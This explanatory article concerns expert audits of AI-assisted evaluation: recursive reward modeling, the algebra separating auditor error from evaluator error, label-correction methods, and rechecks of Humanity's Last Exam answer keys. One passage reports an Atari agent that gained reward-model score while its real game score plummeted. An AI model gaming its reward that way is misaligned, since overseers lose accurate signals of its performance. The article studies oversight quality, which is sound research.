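# Telling expert auditor error from real failure of AI-assisted evaluation

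## What an expert audit of AI-assisted evaluation measures

In AI-assisted evaluation, people judge an AI system's output with help from other AI systems. Someone checking whether a long program works, or whether a summary of a medical record is accurate, may get a list of suspected faults from an AI critic, a digest of the source material, or a verdict on one part of the work. Developers want this help because they rely on human judgements to train and test their systems, and people judge poorly when the work is very long or technical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, includes AI assistance for human raters but warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

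An expert audit checks the verdicts produced by AI-assisted evaluation. Specialists in the subject (the auditors) judge a sample of the same items for themselves, and the evaluation team counts how often the two sets of verdicts differ. Experts also make mistakes, and they disagree with one another on hard questions, so a difference alone does not show who was wrong.

### Evaluation in levels

Reward modeling is a way of training an AI system on human judgements. A person rates or compares outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This depends on the person being able to tell good output from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives machine code, corporate networks and folded proteins as cases where an unaided person may be unable to judge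 the output, and proposes recursive reward modeling to address this.

The procedure starts with an agent, A₁, whose work a person can judge alone. Once trained, A₁ helps the person judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ then helps with A₃, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps evaluate Aₖ. The helper does a different task from the agent being judged. Without help, for example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel in full. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and a person can judge the results well enough to train the helper.

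The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, unless the answer comes with an explanation. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" with no explanation is such an answer, so an auditor who checks one must redo the evaluation.

A single step of assistance does seem to help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022) found that people who saw a model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. For several steps, the clearest example is still an early one, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021), which used GPT-3. Software cut each book into about 200 passages on average, and the model summarised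 each passage. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which gave about 20 longer-range summaries per book, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. At each level, human labelers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and these comparisons trained the reward model. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, while each smaller task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise one.

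Each height in this tree corresponds to a level, which is a stage of recursive evaluation whose verdicts help produce the verdicts of the stage above. The book project passed summaries up the tree instead of verdicts, but the dependence was the same, because labelers used the model's work from one height to help them judge at the next.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, studied something closer to a chain of verdicts. Their participants answered exam questions, then critiqued pairs of answers, then pairs of those critiques, and so on. With people at every stage, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% for first answers to 83%, 91% and finally 94%. When Qwen models wrote the lower stages and the questions were harder, human accuracy in mathematics peaked at the critique of critiques and fell at the next stage, from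 56% to 55% with the smaller model and from 70% to 66% with the larger. It is also unsettled how recursive reward modeling compares with rival methods of oversight, and a survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), considers it premature to rank them for AI agents in commercial use.

Wen and colleagues could compute accuracy because exams have official answers. The tasks for which developers most want AI-assisted evaluation don't have official answers, so teams turn to experts.

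### How an audit works

The team first defines a verdict. In the simplest case, each item is a question with an AI system's answer, and the verdict is "correct" or "incorrect". The team then randomly samples items at every level, with a known chance of selection for each item.

Sampling every level separately takes more work than measuring the evaluator once and reusing the figure, but reusing it can produce large errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis, which it did not rerun, of three AI judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges passed 84–88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18–48% of those in the longest third. An error rate measured on one kind of item may therefore be a poor guide to another. In the paper's own partly simulated test with four agents, success rates corrected with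 a single reused set of error rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, while estimates that drew on a random human audit stayed within 0.3 points. The paper treats the expert labels as the truth, however, so its result concerns the sampling and does not account for the experts' own mistakes.

Next, an expert judges each sampled item without seeing the AI-assisted verdict or the critiques behind it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing GPT-4's labels first affected crowdworkers who were labeling conversation excerpts by theme. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to 81–87%. Scored against the workers' labels, GPT-4's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels were the same in both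 cases. The task was subjective, and the paper leaves open whether experts would be less influenced than crowdworkers, but a team that wants independent verdicts has little reason to risk showing experts the AI-assisted verdict first.

The auditor should also work from the original material. Wu and colleagues asked labelers to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler one level up could approve a faithful summary of that false statement, and an auditor with the same inputs would approve it too, so the audit would record a match.

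Finally, the team counts the differences and describes the outcome with three rates. Two of them refer to the *true verdict*, which is the verdict a judge with all the relevant information would reach by applying the stated criterion without error.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Can the team observe it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Evaluation error rate | Share of items on which the AI-assisted verdict is wrong | No |
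| *e* | Auditor error rate | Share of items on which an auditor's verdict is wrong | No |
| *d* | Audit discrepancy rate | Share of audited items on which the AI-assisted verdict and an auditor's verdict differ | Yes |

Many studies close the gap between *d* and *a* by naming a gold standard, a reference verdict that they treat as free of error. If the auditor's verdict is the gold standard, *e* is assumed to be zero and every discrepancy counts against the evaluation. For example, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that an AI fact-checker reached 87.7% accuracy on 1,918 sentences, where "accuracy" means agreement with "golden" labels from high-quality human raters. The remaining 12.3% is a discrepancy rate, which equals the fact-checker's error rate only if the golden labels are perfect or their errors happen to cancel out.

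We have reason to doubt that human references are perfect. In the book project, two labelers who had each read the full book agreed on the relative quality of the model's summaries only about 80% of the time. If one summary in each pair was better, at least one labeler was wrong in about a fifth of the comparisons. A better reference is also hard to get. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking claims in networks of AI agents, describes a regress. Measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires ground truth, but the available ground truth is incomplete, and improving it takes a stronger judge, whose accuracy someone must then measure. Its argument concerns AI judges and software tests, but it applies equally to a panel of professors.

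### Three causes of a discrepancy

An expert auditor can disagree with an AI-assisted verdict because the verdict is wrong. Suppose a system calculates a child's dose of a drug and misplaces a decimal point. The AI critic confirms that the formula is correct and the human rater accepts the answer, but a pharmacist auditing the item works through the numbers and rejects it.

When an auditor disagrees with an AI-assisted verdict, the auditor may be wrong. Suppose an answer states that mature human red blood cells have no mitochondria, and the AI-assisted evaluation rightly marks it "correct". The auditor, a physician in a hurry, thinks of immature red blood cells, which do have mitochondria, and marks the answer "incorrect".

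The item itself may instead be defective, meaning that the question is ambiguous, unanswerable or supplied with a wrong answer key. For example, a question might ask whether a spoken agreement to sell a house is binding, without naming a country. The system answers that it is not. The AI-assisted evaluation accepts this answer because it assumes a country that requires a written contract, while the auditor, who practises where courts enforce some spoken sales, rejects it. Neither has made a mistake of law. Without the country there is no single true verdict, so *a* and *e* have no meaning for this item until someone rewrites the question. When the answer key is wrong, a true verdict does exist, but an evaluation that follows the key will miss it, and so would a better evaluator that trusted the same key.

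All of these appear on the audit sheet as two verdicts that do not match. Depending on the cause, the team would have to repair the evaluator, brief or replace the auditor, or correct the question. Some errors do not appear on the sheet at all, because when the evaluation and the auditor both accept a wrong answer, their verdicts match and *d* does not change.

### A rise from 9.5% to 18.5%

Suppose a team audits two levels of a recursive evaluation and finds a discrepancy rate *d* of 9.5% at the first level and 18.5% at the second. The samples are large enough to rule out chance, so what got worse?

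These two figures would appear if the evaluation's error rate had stayed at 5% while the auditors' error rate rose from 5% to 15%. A team that treats its experts as a gold standard will instead conclude that the evaluation's error rate has nearly doubled.

Both stories are plausible, because the tasks become harder and broader from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the agent it helps train, or whether ensembles of agents and deliberate error-hunting could reduce them. In the book project, mistakes at lower levels did compound. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives a formula for this risk. If each of *k* stages errs with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For three stages that are each right 85% of the time, that chance is 0.39.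 The formula assumes that the stages err independently and that no later stage repairs an earlier error, so it describes a chain without the safeguards that Leike and colleagues considered.

The labelers also had more trouble higher in the tree. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another less often when they rated the summaries as less coherent, and summary quality fell toward the top of the tree. These labelers were not auditors with access to the whole book, so the finding does not give a value for *e*, but it does make a constant *e* a poor default assumption.

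The team has to act on one reading or the other, and either mistake does harm. If it blames the evaluation when the auditors were at fault, work goes back to experts, at 12 hours a book in Wu and colleagues' study, and raters lose assistance that was helping them. If the team also retrains the evaluator on the auditors' verdicts, it will teach a mostly correct system the auditors' mistakes.

If the team blames the auditors when the evaluation was at fault, it trusts a failing evaluator, whose verdicts then shape the next level. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari result that shows how far this can go. An agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more reward from the model while its actual game score plummeted.

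Jain and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a smaller scale, in individual raters judging 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71% for raters without help. When it was wrong, raters who saw the same information scored significantly below the 62% that raters achieved without help. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were correct 79% of the time when the fact-checker was right, and did not do measurably worse than raters without help when it was wrong.

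## Why one expert verdict per item cannot settle the question

The figures of 9.5% and 18.5% come from a short calculation. When a verdict can only be "correct" or "incorrect", two verdicts on the same item differ if exactly one of them is wrong. Write *b* for the share of items on which the AI-assisted evaluation and the auditor are both wrong. The evaluation alone is then wrong on *a* − *b* of the items, and the auditor alone on *e* − *b*. Adding these gives the audit discrepancy rate:

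*d* = *a* + *e* − 2*b*

If the errors are independent, so that an auditor is no more likely to slip on an item the evaluation got wrong than on any other, then *b* = *ae* and

*d* = *a* + *e* − 2*ae*

With both error rates at 5%, *d* is 9.5%. Raising either rate to 15% gives the same *d*, 18.5%, because swapping *a* and *e* leaves the formula unchanged.

Suppose the team audits 10,000 items, and the evaluation's error rate is 15% while the auditors' is 5%. The evaluation alone is wrong on 1,425 items, the auditors alone on 425, and both on 75. If the error rates are swapped, so are the 1,425 and the 425. There are 1,850 mismatches either way, but the evaluation is wrong in 77% of them in the first case and 23% in the second.

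The audit therefore supplies one equation with two unknowns. Auditing more items gives a more precise *d* and leaves the ambiguity where it was. If the team knew *e*, it could solve for *a*:

*a* = (*d* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

| Assumed auditor error rate *e* | *a* if *d* = 9.5% | *a* if *d* = 18.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 10% | impossible | 10.6% |
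| 15% | impossible | 5.0% |

"Impossible" marks the cases in which *a* would have to be negative. The gold-standard reading is the top row.

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) studied this situation for software that sorts items into categories. It assumed that the human labeler's error rate was known and that the labeler and the software erred independently. A team that doesn't know this rate can still report how much its result depends on it. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on CT scans, had only the radiologists' agreed final readings, so its team could not measure how often individual readers differed. The team recomputed the software's accuracy assuming that the readings caught 95%, 97% or 99% of strokes and correctly cleared 97%, 99% or 99.9% of the other patients. It also tried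 50,000 random combinations of these two rates and threw out those that implied a negative number of patients.

If the two kinds of error are not independent, their overlap *b* can be anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two error rates. For a given *e*, the evaluation error rate *a* then has a wider range, from *d* − *e* to *d* + *e*. At *d* = 18.5%, *a* is between 13.5% and 23.5% if auditors err 5% of the time, and between 3.5% and 33.5% if they err 15% of the time. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for the dependent case.

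### Comparing one level with the next

Suppose the auditors' error rate is the same at both levels and errors are independent. Then

change in *d* = (1 − 2*e*) × change in *a*

At *e* = 5%, a 10-point rise in the evaluation error rate raises *d* by 9 points (from 9.5% to 18.5%). At *e* = 15% it raises *d* by 7 points, and at 25% by 5. Error-prone auditors therefore make a deteriorating evaluation look steadier than it is, but *d* still moves in the right direction as long as they are right more than half the time. A team can therefore use *d* to compare two versions of an evaluation at a single level, with the same auditors and items.

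The items change from one level to the next, so *e* can change too. If the evaluation's error rate fell from 5% to 3% while the auditors' rose from 5% to 17%, *d* would double from 9.5% to 19% even though the evaluation had improved. If the evaluation's error rate fell from 15% to 5% while the auditors' rose from 5% to 15%, *d* would stay at 18.5% and the team would see neither change.

### Errors on good outputs and errors on bad ones

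Real evaluators often have different error rates on good and bad outputs, though the discussion so far has assumed equal rates. *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, reports that three experts checked every verdict of an AI judge on two tests. On one test, the judge made 294 errors in 3,768 verdicts, and 293 of them were rejections of right answers. On the other, it wrongly rejected 18 answers and wrongly accepted 16. The experts could see the judge's decisions as they checked them, which may have lowered the error counts but hardly explains the 293-to-1 split.

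Two rates describe such an evaluator better than one. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of good outputs that it accepts. Its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. It wrongly accepts the remaining bad outputs, a share *f* = 1 − specificity. If a share θ of all outputs is good, the evaluation error rate is

*a* = θ(1 − *s*) + (1 − θ)*f*

An error rate can rise even if nobody judges worse. Suppose an evaluation accepts 90% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity). If 90% of the outputs are good, it errs on 12% of them. If only half are good, it errs on 20%. Harder tasks will often produce more bad outputs, so *a* and *e* may both change between difficulty levels for this reason alone.

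The direction of the errors also affects *d*. Suppose that 80% of outputs are good, the evaluation errs on 5% of items and the auditors err on 15%. Assume conditional independence, which means that once the true verdict is fixed, one rater's chance of error does not depend on whether another rater errs. If all the errors are wrong acceptances, they all fall among the 20% of outputs that are bad, so they often coincide and *d* is 12.5%. If the evaluation's errors are all wrong acceptances and the auditors' are all wrong rejections, the two never err on the same item and *d* is 20%.

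Epidemiologists face a related problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave the adjustment. For an evaluation, the share of outputs accepted, *p*, consists of good outputs rightly accepted and bad ones wrongly accepted, so *p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ). Solving for the share of good outputs gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

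θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The evaluation with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity accepts 60% of outputs when half of them are good. The correction recovers the true share of good outputs: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often, in which case *p* contains no information about θ.

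An audit sheet does record more than *d*, since it shows who accepted the output in each mismatch. Suppose 10,000 audited items break down like this:

| | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation accepts | 6,475 | 1,225 |
| Evaluation rejects | 625 | 1,675 |

The discrepancy rate is again 18.5%. If each party were equally likely to err on good and bad outputs, and their errors were conditionally independent given the output's true quality, these counts would be enough to determine the error rates and the share of good outputs. The only solution in which both parties do better than chance has *a* at 5%, *e* at 15% and 80% of outputs good. Without the assumption of equal errors, there are five unknowns (θ and two rates for each party), but four counts with a fixed total give only three equations. Each row below reproduces the counts, apart from rounding.

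| Case | Good outputs | Evaluation accepts (good / bad) | Auditor accepts (good / bad) | *a* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors err more | 80% | 95% / 5% | 85% / 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Evaluation errs more | 73% | 92% / 35% | 95% / 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Auditors never err | 71% | 91% / 42% | 100% / 0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Evaluation never errs | 77% | 100% / 0% | 84% / 27% | 0% | 18.5% |

A team could choose among these rows by insisting that errors are symmetrical, but the judge in *LazyMem* is a warning against that.

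### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Several recent methods use human labels to correct the scores of an AI judge, a model that gives verdicts on its own. The same statistics apply to AI-assisted verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Rogan–Gladen correction. Its method compares human and judge labels on a small calibration set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those estimates to correct the judge's acceptance rate on a much larger set without human labels. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 200 calibration items and 1,000 test items, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

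Prediction-powered inference estimates the same quantity without needing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average verdict on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's verdicts exceeded the human labels on the calibration set. If the judge accepts 77% of outputs in both sets and people accept 71% of the calibration set, the estimate is 77 − 6 = 71%.

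*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that, with large samples and randomly drawn calibration items, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version, PPI++, does better still. The paper also reports a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is of little use for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1.

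All of these results take the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Chen and colleagues define their target as the average human label. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests whether a model's failure rate stays below a chosen limit, estimates the judge's error rates from labels that it treats as ground truth. This is reasonable for a win rate on Chatbot Arena, which is meant to measure what people prefer, but a pharmacist's approval of a drug dose is only evidence that the dose is correct.

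In the case where the auditors err more, 80% of the outputs are in truth good, but the evaluation accepts 77% and the auditors accept 71%. Correcting the evaluation's estimate with prediction-powered inference gives 71%, as in the sum above. This replaces the evaluation's errors with the auditors' errors, so an estimate that was 3 points too low is now 9 points too low.

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the same 71%. The evaluation appears to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58% when measured against the auditors' labels, although both are really 95%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* describes the same problem in medicine, where errors in the reference test distort the measured sensitivity and specificity of a new test. Both corrected figures are good estimates of the share of outputs the auditors would accept, but a team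 that reports them as the share that is correct is again assuming *e* = 0.

Label errors also undermine the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues showed that it remains unbiased when the share of good outputs differs between the calibration set and the test set, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased under such a shift. But sensitivity and specificity measured against fallible labels depend on the share of good outputs, so reusing one level's figures at the next can mislead. Suppose that share falls from 80% to 60% at the next level, while the evaluation and the auditors judge exactly as well as before. The evaluation accepts 59% of outputs, which is only a point off. Correcting that with the sensitivity and specificity measured at the previous level gives an estimate of 34%.

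Reusing a judge's calibration can give wrong results even with perfect labels, if the judge's real error rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/*J*. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, one AI judge had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used a single calibration to compare two models in the MMLU-Pro tests, the estimated difference in one comparison was confidently negative although the true difference was positive.

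*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more careful about labels than most papers in this area. It defines accuracy as agreement with the supplied labels unless marked otherwise. To find out whether the difference between two AI judges came from the judges or from the labels, the team picked out every item, from a set of 990, on which at least one AI judge disagreed with the label. People then rejudged these items without seeing the labels, and also judged a sample of items on which both AI judges matched the label. The paper treats the results as a sensitivity analysis, not as a new accuracy figure, because the team replaced labels only on the items people had rejudged.

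### Correcting the human labels as well

An appendix to Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, extends the correction to the people. It gives human labelers their own sensitivity, *s*ₕ, and their own rate of wrongly accepting bad outputs, *f*ₕ. If they accept a share *h* of all outputs, then *h* = *s*ₕθ + *f*ₕ(1 − θ), and

θ = (*h* − *f*ₕ) / (*s*ₕ − *f*ₕ)

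This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the auditor in place of the screening test. In the case where the auditors err more, it gives (0.71 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.80, the true share of good outputs.

The appendix then recovers the judge's own error rates from the joint counts:

share both accept = *s*ₕ × *s*θ + *f*ₕ × *f*(1 − θ)

share only the judge accepts = (1 − *s*ₕ) × *s*θ + (1 − *f*ₕ) × *f*(1 − θ)

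Once *s*ₕ and *f*ₕ are known, these are two linear equations in two unknowns, *s*θ and *f*(1 − θ). The audit sheet above has 6,475 and 1,225 items in these two cells. Solving gives *s*θ = 0.76 and *f*(1 − θ) = 0.01, so the evaluation accepts 95% of good outputs (0.76 / 0.80) and 5% of bad ones (0.01 / 0.20).

The formula works only under demanding conditions. The team must already know the human error rates, or estimate them on outputs whose true verdict it has established by adjudication (further review, discussion or a senior expert). Auditors must accept good outputs at a different rate from bad ones, or the formula divides by zero. Recovering the judge's rates also requires the judge's and the human's verdicts to be conditionally independent given the true verdict. The human error rates must apply to the items under audit, so rates measured on easy items cannot be used for harder ones.

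The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because it multiplies the audit's sampling variance by roughly 1 / (*s*ₕ − *f*ₕ)², which is about 2 for auditors who err 15% of the time. Any uncertainty about *s*ₕ and *f*ₕ adds further imprecision, which auditing more items does not reduce.

Choi and colleagues derive all this algebraically and do not test it on human labels. Their experiments address how best to spend a labeling budget, and they use answer keys to multiple-choice questions in place of human verification. Similar algebra appeared earlier in medicine. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes a correction by Staquet and colleagues that also requires known error rates for the reference test and conditional independence.

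The accuracy of the result depends on the human error rates used to calculate it. If the team assumes its auditors accept 95% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, the same 10,000 items yield an estimated evaluation error rate of 15% instead of 5%. The team cannot tell from the counts which assumption is right. Choi and colleagues conclude that when human reliability is unknown, one fallible label per output generally isn't enough to determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions, repeated labels or adjudication.

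Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe the choice in similar terms. Prediction-powered inference and related methods assume nothing about the AI's errors but need gold-standard labels, and researchers without such labels have to make assumptions about their raters. Egami and Shin's method needs at least three imperfect verdicts per item, and the errors in those verdicts must be independent given the true verdict and observable features such as text difficulty. An ordinary audit has two verdicts per item, so a second auditor would supply the third.

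## How often experts err or disagree on expert-written question sets

The case for a second auditor depends on how often experts are wrong. Question sets that experts wrote to test AI systems are one place to look for realistic values of *e*, because other experts have since rechecked them and disputed many of the official answers.

Critics have reviewed one of these sets, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), several times. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects. One asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Each question has a short official answer, the answer key, so that software can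 grade responses. A wrong key is therefore an expert's error, usually made by the person who knew the question best.

### How wrong keys got into the exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question with its answer and a written solution. Software then put the question to several leading AI models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

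The reviewers had graduate degrees and picked questions in their own fields. They were instructed to check that the answer made sense, unless they lacked the background or solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes on average. A reviewer who doubted the answer could mark the question "unsure". Approval therefore meant that a question looked suitable, and if the answer required a long derivation, the contributor may have been the only person who had worked through it.

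The test against AI models also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question looks hard. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 2,100 would have passed the test and made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. The real proportions are unknown, and some attempts were probably new versions of old questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) also traces the exam's errors to this way of selecting questions.

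### The organisers' audits

Before release, the organisers audited two samples of 200 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the later *Nature* version of their paper, explains that the auditors were students from top US universities, who had to solve the questions in full. When an auditor flagged an error, the organisers, the auditor and the question's author discussed it until they agreed.

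The first audit looked for common kinds of imprecise question, such as open-ended ones or those that relied on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, then drew a new sample for the second audit. They estimated the final "expert disagreement rate" at 15.4%. If that estimate comes from the second sample, its margin of sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way.

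It is unclear which way the procedure biased the figure. A question's author often knows things that a student doesn't, so letting the author reply removes some of the auditors' mistakes. But the organisers offered co-authorship for every accepted question and prizes of up to $5,000 for the best, so authors also had a stake in their questions, and their replies may have removed some valid objections too.

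The organisers later ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers and another chance for authors to reply. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed, so about 7 in every 25 questions that drew an objection were cleared.

Phan and colleagues report that several of these reversals happened because one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. If the final decisions were right, the reviewers who objected had made the same kind of mistake as the physician in the red blood cell example. An audit with one expert per item would have recorded each of those objections as an error in the answer key.

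### FutureHouse's 29%

FutureHouse reached a harsher conclusion in 2025 after checking the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with independent subject experts and Crow, one of its AI agents for searching scientific literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. In Ríos's rounded breakdown, peer-reviewed work contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict could depend on how one read the question. Some of those questions would count as defective, so the total share of defective questions may exceed 29%.

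On 321 questions, the difference between 18% and 29% is about 35 questions. Much of it comes from procedure. Counting every question with one dissenting reviewer, a rule the organisers describe as close to the one their critics used, raises the organisers' figure to 25%. The remaining difference is 4 points, or about 13 questions.

The organisers offer two further explanations. Some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but a few outside reviewers had looked for sources supporting an answer as if the question were open-ended. The second explanation could easily account for 13 questions. The first is weaker, because unpublished experiments can explain why an answer has no support in the literature, but they don't explain as well why papers contradict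 it.

Even if procedure accounted for all 35 questions, we still wouldn't know which procedure was closer to the truth. The formula for the audit discrepancy rate applies here too, with the answer key in place of the AI-assisted verdict and FutureHouse in place of the auditor. Suppose that 18% of the keys are wrong and that FutureHouse's mistakes are independent of the contributors'. FutureHouse would then have to be wrong about 17% of the questions to produce a 29% discrepancy. If it was wrong about only 5%, the same discrepancy would mean that 27% of the keys are wrong. Neither 5% nor 17% is an absurd error rate for a check that relies on finding the right paper.

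### The same questions, counted two ways

Physicists Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) produced another estimate in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* while gathering difficult physics problems for testing AI monitors, which are models that look for errors in another model's reasoning. They selected 99 HLE questions that needed several steps of physical reasoning and had a short, exact answer. Close review found that 16 of the 99 answer keys (16%) were incorrect or physically impossible.

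Nine questions were set aside for a pilot study, and 11 of the remaining 90 were later dropped. Some of those 11 were ill-posed or contradicted themselves, and others had more than one defensible answer. One question, on metal fatigue, couldn't be answered without a maximum number of stress cycles, which it didn't state. The answer key assumed ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. Of the 79 remaining questions, 14 needed a corrected key.

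In total, 25 of 90 questions (28%) had either a wrong key or a fault in the question itself. So the same team would report 16% or 28% on almost the same questions, depending on whether it counted ambiguity. This may also partly explain why the organisers and FutureHouse differ, since a "misleading" answer is a broader category than a wrong one.

### HLE-Verified

The largest recheck, *HLE-Verified*, is a project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and covers all 2,500 questions in the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

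Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged, but the other 73% is not necessarily wrong. The team confirmed a question only if it had positive evidence that both the question and its key were sound. It also counted a question as revised when the only fault was in the contributor's written solution, which does not affect grading. The size of the uncertain group also depends partly on what the team was able to check. The team marked the keys of about two thirds or more of the physics questions it did not confirm at the first stage as uncertain, while Yeadon and colleagues, who had physicists to work on the problem, settled most of theirs.

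A more useful figure is the share of questions that were faulty, which can be estimated from the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues tested leading models on the text-only questions before and after revision. Most models gained 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose statement or key had been faulty. If scores changed only on those questions, the overall gain equals the gain on them multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the faulty questions and 9.95 overall, which implies a share of about 26%. Four other models give the same result, and the remaining two in the results table give 24% and 29%.

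About a quarter of the text-only questions had a statement or key that the team thought worth changing. That is well above the organisers' 15.4%, though some of the changes were minor. In computer science, for example, 95% of the faults in question statements were errors in notation or terminology.

### Whether the gains are circular

AI models helped to check HLE-Verified, so the higher scores could be partly circular. Suppose several models share a misconception and give the same wrong answer to a question. If the team replaces a correct key with that answer because the models agree, those models will score higher even though the exam has become worse.

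The procedure left some room for this. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question and several models attempted it eight times each. In-house experts saw both the judgments and the attempts before deciding. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, models could also propose some, and in-house experts settled on the final version.

Zhai and colleagues say that they did not treat agreement among models as proof of a correct answer and that experts made the final decisions. But their appendix includes one prompt that gives earlier models' answers to the model proposing a repair, and another that tells a model it is the "final adjudicator" of the candidates. The experts also knew what the models had answered, which may have influenced them, as GPT-4's labels influenced the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' study.

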